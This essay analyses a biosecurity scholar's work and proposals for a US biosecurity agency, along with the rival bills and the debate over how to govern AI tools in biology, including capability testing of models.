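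Senator Tom Cotton's office lists the commission itself, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium and several biotechnology companies among the bill's supporters. Evans worked for the commission and sits on the consortium's council, so their support provides little independent evidence that Evans's judgement is sound. The support of Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies is more informative, because they sell synthetic DNA and the bill would regulate them. The bill may also benefit them, since companies that already screen would no longer have to compete with ones that don't.

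The bill had not passed by December 2026. On 3 December, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and other organisations sent Congress a joint letter urging it to act, according to a press release distributed through Targeted News Service. The bill will lapse if it is not passed before the current Congress ends in early January.

In its announcement of Evans's September 2026 talk, the GES Center at North Carolina State University describes a new government agency as "currently the subject of draft legislation in Congress". The announcement does not identify the draft, but it is very unlikely to be the BMIA as introduced, which only raises the question of whether a new entity is necessary.

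### Other plans for an agency

In 2024, before the commission proposed a single agency, David Gillum, Rebecca Moritz and Gregory Koblentz called for a National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency (NBBA) to oversee life science research regardless of who funds it. The agency would take over the Select Agent Program and the permits for importing pathogens, along with many other responsibilities. It would fund safety research but not high-risk biology, to avoid a conflict of interest.

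Gillum (2025), in *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, explains why approving a proposal is not enough. In Gillum's example, a researcher removes a gene from ordinary *E. coli* to study what it does, then puts it back on a small ring of DNA to confirm the result. Occasionally the bacterium grows far too many surface filaments, which can accompany greater virulence. No checklist would have stopped the project at the start, and a junior scientist might not realise that the "shaggy" microbe matters. Gillum therefore wants oversight during the work and again before publication. Evans's letter praises this example and says the NBBA is in line with recommendation 4.4a.

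They differ on independence. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agency separate from any department that funds, conducts or promotes life science research. That would rule out Commerce, though the commission counts the department's record of promoting industry as an advantage. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, agrees with the commission that an agency is needed but also wants it to be independent. FAS in effect wants the same when it asks for protection from any one sector's influence. The commission has a point that an office close to industry would understand it better, but that office would also license laboratories and enforce rules, and a promoter of biotechnology would have a reason to be lenient.

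A central body could also differ greatly from the one Evans has in mind. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a rival bill, would set up a board to review high-risk research before it receives federal money. The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*, which supports the bill, reports that a Senate committee approved it by 11 votes to 2. Gillum objects that only one of the nine reviewers would have a background in biosafety, and that the board would look only at proposals. It would probably miss risks that emerge after the research begins.

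### Objections and replies

One correspondent in Issues in Science and Technology, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, worries about politics. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the previous administration's policy on risky pathogen research, which the order blamed for allowing "dangerous" work. If each administration does this, no agency will have time to build expertise. Snyder and colleagues think independence would limit political influence, but the agency they propose would report to the President. Dividing responsibility among agencies offers little protection either, since a single order changed the policy everywhere. Their proposal to turn funding conditions into regulations is a better safeguard, because regulations are harder to reverse.

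The former FBI agent objects that top-down oversight cannot anticipate every new technique. In the agent's experience, early warnings came from scientists who noticed something wrong, never from lists. Most of the agency's supporters would agree, which is why they want no-fault reporting. But people may be reluctant to confide in an agency that can take away their licence. Snyder and colleagues address this by putting technical assistance and regulation in separate offices, and the commission's plan would be better if it did the same.

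A programme director at the National Academies points out that the government set up a similar body in 2004, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which produced criteria for identifying worrying research and guidelines for overseeing it. But the board only gives advice, and can't inspect a laboratory or fund a new screening tool. Still, its charter has changed over the years, and a new agency's mission could drift too.

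Evans's letter argues that the "liquefaction" of agencies with biosafety roles has created an opportunity for deeper reform. The same disruption could equally be a reason to wait, because experienced staff may leave during a reorganisation and the old programmes have to keep working in the meantime.

There is little evidence that consolidation improves safety. Snyder and colleagues note that Switzerland, Canada and the United Kingdom divide oversight among fewer agencies than the United States does and still have very productive scientists. This suggests that consolidation need not stifle research, but it does not show that laboratories there are safer. They also find little evidence on whether many existing American requirements work, so it will be difficult to tell whether a new agency has improved anything.

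### One agency and many experiments

Evans and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2020 that different organisations should run many experiments in governance and compare their results. A single agency with uniform rules seems to conflict with this approach, because if every laboratory follows the same procedure, there is nothing to compare it with. A central agency would also have its own favourite tools, and in time it would look mainly for the problems those tools can detect.

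On the other hand, agencies now learn little from the differences in how they work. Those differences exist because Congress gave them different jobs, and few agencies write down what they expect to happen or check afterwards. A central body could collect near misses from all of them and run controlled trials, such as letting some universities use a new review procedure while others keep the old one. FAS's requirements allow for this, and the BMIA's sandbox is a modest start.

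Whether it happens depends on details that FAS has not settled. An agency that designs, tests and enforces a rule has a strong incentive to find that the rule works. Outsiders would need access to the results, and the agency would have to allow different approaches long enough to learn from them. Congress might not be so patient, particularly after an accident. The commission's other aim, to give industry a clear and standard set of rules, also conflicts with experimenting.

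### STS inside government

Evans has begun to study this campaign. According to the GES Center, the September 2026 talk was to cover using STS to build a coalition for the agency as well as to design it. Another topic was "code-switching", or changing how one speaks to suit the audience.

The notice doesn't give examples of code-switching, but Evans's writing and the documents Evans worked on suggest some. The *Science* paper used the term "experiment", while later texts refer to a sandbox, a prototype or a software update. In Washington, Evans presented reform as a way to "unlock American potential" and support a "broader American renewal", phrases that are uncommon in STS journals. Evans's letter to *Issues in Science and Technology* is closer to the academic work. Evans remarks there that Gillum draws on STS "without saying so", and repeats a distinction made with Emma Frow between "caring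 for" a concern and "taking care of" it by ticking a box.

Some of this is only a change in vocabulary, but one argument has also changed. Evans and Palmer wrote in 2017 that apparently technical responses to gene drives also determine who gets a say. The FAS paper recommends bringing in several sectors because this is "critical for accuracy, not a democratic courtesy". Officials may well find this reason easier to accept. But an agency that consulted people only to make its assessments more accurate would have little reason to listen to those who accepted its estimate of a risk but still did not want to live with it.

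## How the work came to bear on AI

AI appears in Evans's work mainly as an example of what list-based control misses. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, a spring 2022 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, begins with researchers at an American pharmaceutical company who used AI to predict whether possible drugs would be toxic. The organisers of an international security conference invited them to talk about how somebody might misuse their models. The researchers had never considered this, although they had worked with neurotoxins and Ebola. They then set a model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 that were probably lethal, including a known nerve agent and many new molecules that the model rated as more potent than existing chemical weapons.

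The researchers meant well, and nothing in the oversight system prompted them to think about misuse. Evans argues that federal policy on dual use research of concern did not cover AI tools for biology or organisms modified to cause harm other than disease. A list could have flagged the known nerve agent once the model had proposed it, but not molecules that nobody had thought of, and the company could not have learned from it beforehand that its software was worth worrying about.

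Evans concludes that attention to security should begin when researchers design a project and extend to all research. The case supports starting early better than it supports including all research. It shows that experts can work close to a danger for years without noticing it, but it is one case, from a field with an obvious connection to poisons. The molecules were also only predictions, and somebody would still have had to make them.

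### Proposals for the commission

Evans addressed the essay to the NSCEB, which was about to start work, and joined its staff about a year later. Evans wanted science students to learn from high school on how society shapes research and whose security the existing rules protect, much as iGEM already tried to teach its participants. Most researchers have little incentive to spend time on such questions, so the usual measures of a productive career would have to change too.

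The National Science Foundation already judges grant applications partly by their "broader impacts", and Evans thought this criterion should explicitly include experiments in security governance. One possible model was DARPA, where programme managers set up advisory groups on legal, ethical and dual-use questions while they are still planning a programme. Evans, who has advised a DARPA programme, reports that these groups have affected both the calls for funding and the research itself.

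Peer review would bring in social scientists, people outside academia and, where relevant, members of the intelligence community. The Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute already included security, ethics and legal experts in its reviews, and some journals were trying out security reviews of manuscripts.

One proposal concerns National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), a 1985 directive under which fundamental research should be free of security oversight unless the government classifies it. Evans describes the directive as a Cold War bargain between the government and universities, and wants the commission to consider a new bargain that includes industry and civil society. Evans says this would mean a continuing discussion, not more regulation and reporting.

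Universities might need convincing to reopen the directive, because it gives them a simple rule to point to and they could end up with something worse. Evans answers that the directive has lasted because academia negotiated it on an equal footing with the government, and that the commission should recreate those conditions. *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, the part of the NSCEB's 2025 report that covers oversight, does not mention the directive.

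Many of these measures work through universities and federal grants, but the drug researchers worked for a company. Training might have reached them as students, and journal review might have caught their paper, but a change in the National Science Foundation's grant criteria would probably not have affected them.

### Deciding what gets attention

Even if all research is dual use, and the label no longer helps anyone decide what to examine, Evans does not propose examining everything equally. The essay describes lists as "still essential", though of very limited use for new threats. It criticizes oversight for devoting so many resources to research that officials already know might be concerning that hardly any remain for the rest. Evans wants to correct that imbalance, with much of the extra attention coming from researchers and funders rather than inspectors.

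This deals with part of the objection. But somebody would still have to decide how much effort to divert from pathogens that are certainly dangerous, and the essay has no method for ranking less familiar concerns against them. Evans argues that new threats are most likely to arise in the areas with the least security attention. This is plausible but partly true by definition, since we tend to call a threat new when nobody was watching for it. It also leaves open how serious such threats would be.

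Evans wants a system based on curiosity instead of compliance, which also poses a practical problem. A funder with thousands of grants to check will be tempted to replace curiosity with another form to fill in.

### The commission's papers on AI

In January 2024 the NSCEB published a series of short papers on AI and biotechnology. Its staff wrote them with input from the commissioners, and the papers have no individual bylines. Evans led the commission's work on biosecurity and may well have contributed, but Evans's biographies do not list AI among that job's responsibilities. Treating the papers as Evans's own views would be a mistake.

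NSCEB's *Introduction to AI and Biotech* (2024) distinguishes chatbots based on large language models, which anyone can use, from biological design tools, which learn from data such as genetic sequences and at the time required some expertise in both biology and computing. In *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), the commission's staff recommended judging risk by the type of tool, the user's skill and the user's intentions. They worried more about experts using design tools than about language models. They thought language models did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon, because the models added nothing to what was already on the internet and could not replace hands-on training.

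That view of chatbots is now out of date. In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) held a roundtable with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that several participants said general-purpose models could give biological knowledge and help with problem-solving to a wider range of people, some of them potentially malicious. Others cautioned that laboratory work still depends on skills that are hard to write down.

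The commission's *Policy Options for AIxBio* (2024) is closer to Evans's interests. One option is for NIST to set up an independent group to assess AI models, with methods that could vary with the model and the biological risk. The paper also proposes a "sandbox", a Defense Department partnership for demonstrating uses of AI in biotechnology. Evans uses the word to mean a place to test rules.

By 2025 the NSCEB was citing AI mainly as a warning. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, many industry leaders called for a pause on large AI experiments, and the government took a year to create an AI Safety Institute. The commission thought this slow reaction had lowered confidence in the government's ability to oversee a transformative technology, and it did not want the same to happen with biotechnology. It also suggested funding machine learning tools to assess how worrying an unfamiliar sequence or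 organism is, which could help with cases that lists miss if the tools were accurate enough.

### AI in the plan for a new agency

The June 2026 briefing paper on a new biosecurity agency, for which Evans is the contact, has only a few passages on AI. The Federation of American Scientists expects AI to bring threats from novel agents, and it names AI-enabled threats, gene drives and cloud labs (automated laboratories that customers use remotely) as challenges that the government tends to handle haphazardly. One of its seven requirements would extend oversight to "AI-enabled design pathways" and to privately funded research, which could cover a company like the one in the 2022 essay.

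FAS does not explain what overseeing a design pathway would involve. An agency could test the AI model or wait to act until someone ordered the DNA, and the choice would matter a good deal to model developers.

AI also came up only in passing in Evans's September 2026 talk at North Carolina State University, according to the GES Center's summary. But Evans thought a government with the right system in place could assess a new concern, then prototype, test and deploy a response, potentially within six months. That would be very quick for a regulator, though an AI developer could release another model in that time.

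A month earlier, Evans had taken part in a workshop on AI and biology in Washington, which the National Academy of Medicine ran with support from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations. Evans sat on the governance panel on 12 August with Megan Palmer, Evans's longtime co-author, who now works at ARPA-H, a federal health research agency. The agenda, *Preparing for a Future of AI-Enabled Biology* (2026), includes the question of how governance can adapt without quickly becoming outdated. That question is close to Evans's concerns, but Evans was not on the planning committee.

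The GES Center lists a five-minute video of Evans's opening remarks, presumably for the panel, since other people opened the workshop. The National Academy of Medicine's account does not include what any of the speakers said. The workshop will inform a National Academies study on preparing for new biological threats, so Evans's contribution may be easier to judge once the study is published.

### Testing models for dangerous capabilities

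Another approach to AI and biology starts with particular harms. Developers or governments decide which capabilities would be dangerous, test models for them and restrict access where necessary. Four organisations, including FAS, recommended something like this to the commission in April 2024, when Evans was on its staff. In *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options*, Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues (2024) called for mandatory tests of highly capable models before release. At a minimum, the tests would check whether a model could help create new or enhanced agents that could start a pandemic, or make it easier to reintroduce viruses with pandemic potential that are extinct or survive only in laboratories and repositories.

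Hopkins and colleagues argue that such a narrow focus would let the vast majority of work go ahead unobstructed. This answers the problem of priorities better than anything in Evans's essay. But testers with these priorities would probably have passed over the drug company's model, a specialised tool for predicting toxicity, because nerve agents can kill many people but don't start pandemics.

Much of this testing still depends on the companies. No federal law establishes broad powers to regulate AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework for assessing and reducing several kinds of risk, including biological ones. In June, Anthropic proposed that governments require developers of the most advanced models to test those models for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and answer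 to a government agency.

The tests have trouble keeping up with new models. One participant in the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) roundtable pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 dated from 2024 and used models from 2022. FAS therefore suggests a standing capability to run rapid evaluations of how much a model helps people with biological tasks and how that changes over time. It also suggests "managed access", in which riskier capabilities come with tighter restrictions and more monitoring.

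Another option is to agree in advance on restrictions that apply only if a specified capability appears. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a blog post about a National Academies report, praises this as a pragmatic alternative to blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks.

Evans's approach conflicts with capability testing over how much anyone can know in advance. A test checks for a harm that somebody has already described, so a good result is reassuring only about that harm. The 2022 essay also argues that "guards, gates, and guns" help only when it is clear what the threats are and what needs protecting. Managed access is a kind of gate, so that argument applies to it too. But a company with a finished model has to decide whether to release it, and advice to pay attention to the social context of science does little to help it decide.

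Capability testing relies on specialists to make decisions, whereas Evans wants to include people who have benefited less from past research and often suffered its consequences. Several participants in the FAS roundtable suggested publishing some results for democratic accountability and sharing sensitive details through protected channels. This would inform the public about some results but would not necessarily give them a say in what is tested.

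Even so, Evans's method of writing down assumptions would suit capability tests. A test might assume that good written answers about laboratory work lead to success in the laboratory, or that an attacker will use only one model. Participants in the roundtable questioned both assumptions. An evaluator who had recorded them would know which results to distrust as the tools changed. Capability tests would also give experiments in governance something to measure, which the FBI's outreach to biologists, for instance, largely lacked. An if-then rule already resembles a hypothesis, provided somebody checks whether the trigger was the right one.

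Testing models also does not remove the need for oversight elsewhere. In *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense warns that people can download open-source models, modify them and run them without company oversight, and that AI-designed sequences can evade traditional screening. The Commission calls for monitoring at the points where digital designs could become physical material, where FAS also wants broader security.

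Federal policy now focuses on that boundary. According to the Congressional Research Service, a July 2026 policy on high-risk research covers plans to make dangerous agents derived from computer modelling. It does not prohibit purely computational work unless an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern, is involved. In November, the White House required recipients of federal life science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers that check customers and sequences. These duties fall on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on AI model developers. Under both policies, an American drug company could probably still repeat the 2022 exercise.

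### Beyond biology

In these works, Evans discusses AI only in connection with biology and chemistry. They don't cover alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, or the risk that people lose control of such systems. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both cover loss of control alongside biological weapons. Somebody could also try governance experiments on loss of control, but the analogy with biology would need further development. In the September talk, Evans welcomed comparisons with software testing but warned that biological "bugs" are living things that evolve and are much harder to control than software bugs. An AI system that resisted correction would also behave differently from an ordinary software bug.

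Similar vocabulary can also be mistaken for influence. For example, FAS's report on AI recommends "anomaly detection", but the term there means noticing suspicious activity, not finding a case that breaks a regulator's categories. The commission's papers on AI risks and policy options cite none of Evans's publications. Evans's clearest connections to AI policy are the institutions where Evans has worked and the August workshop.
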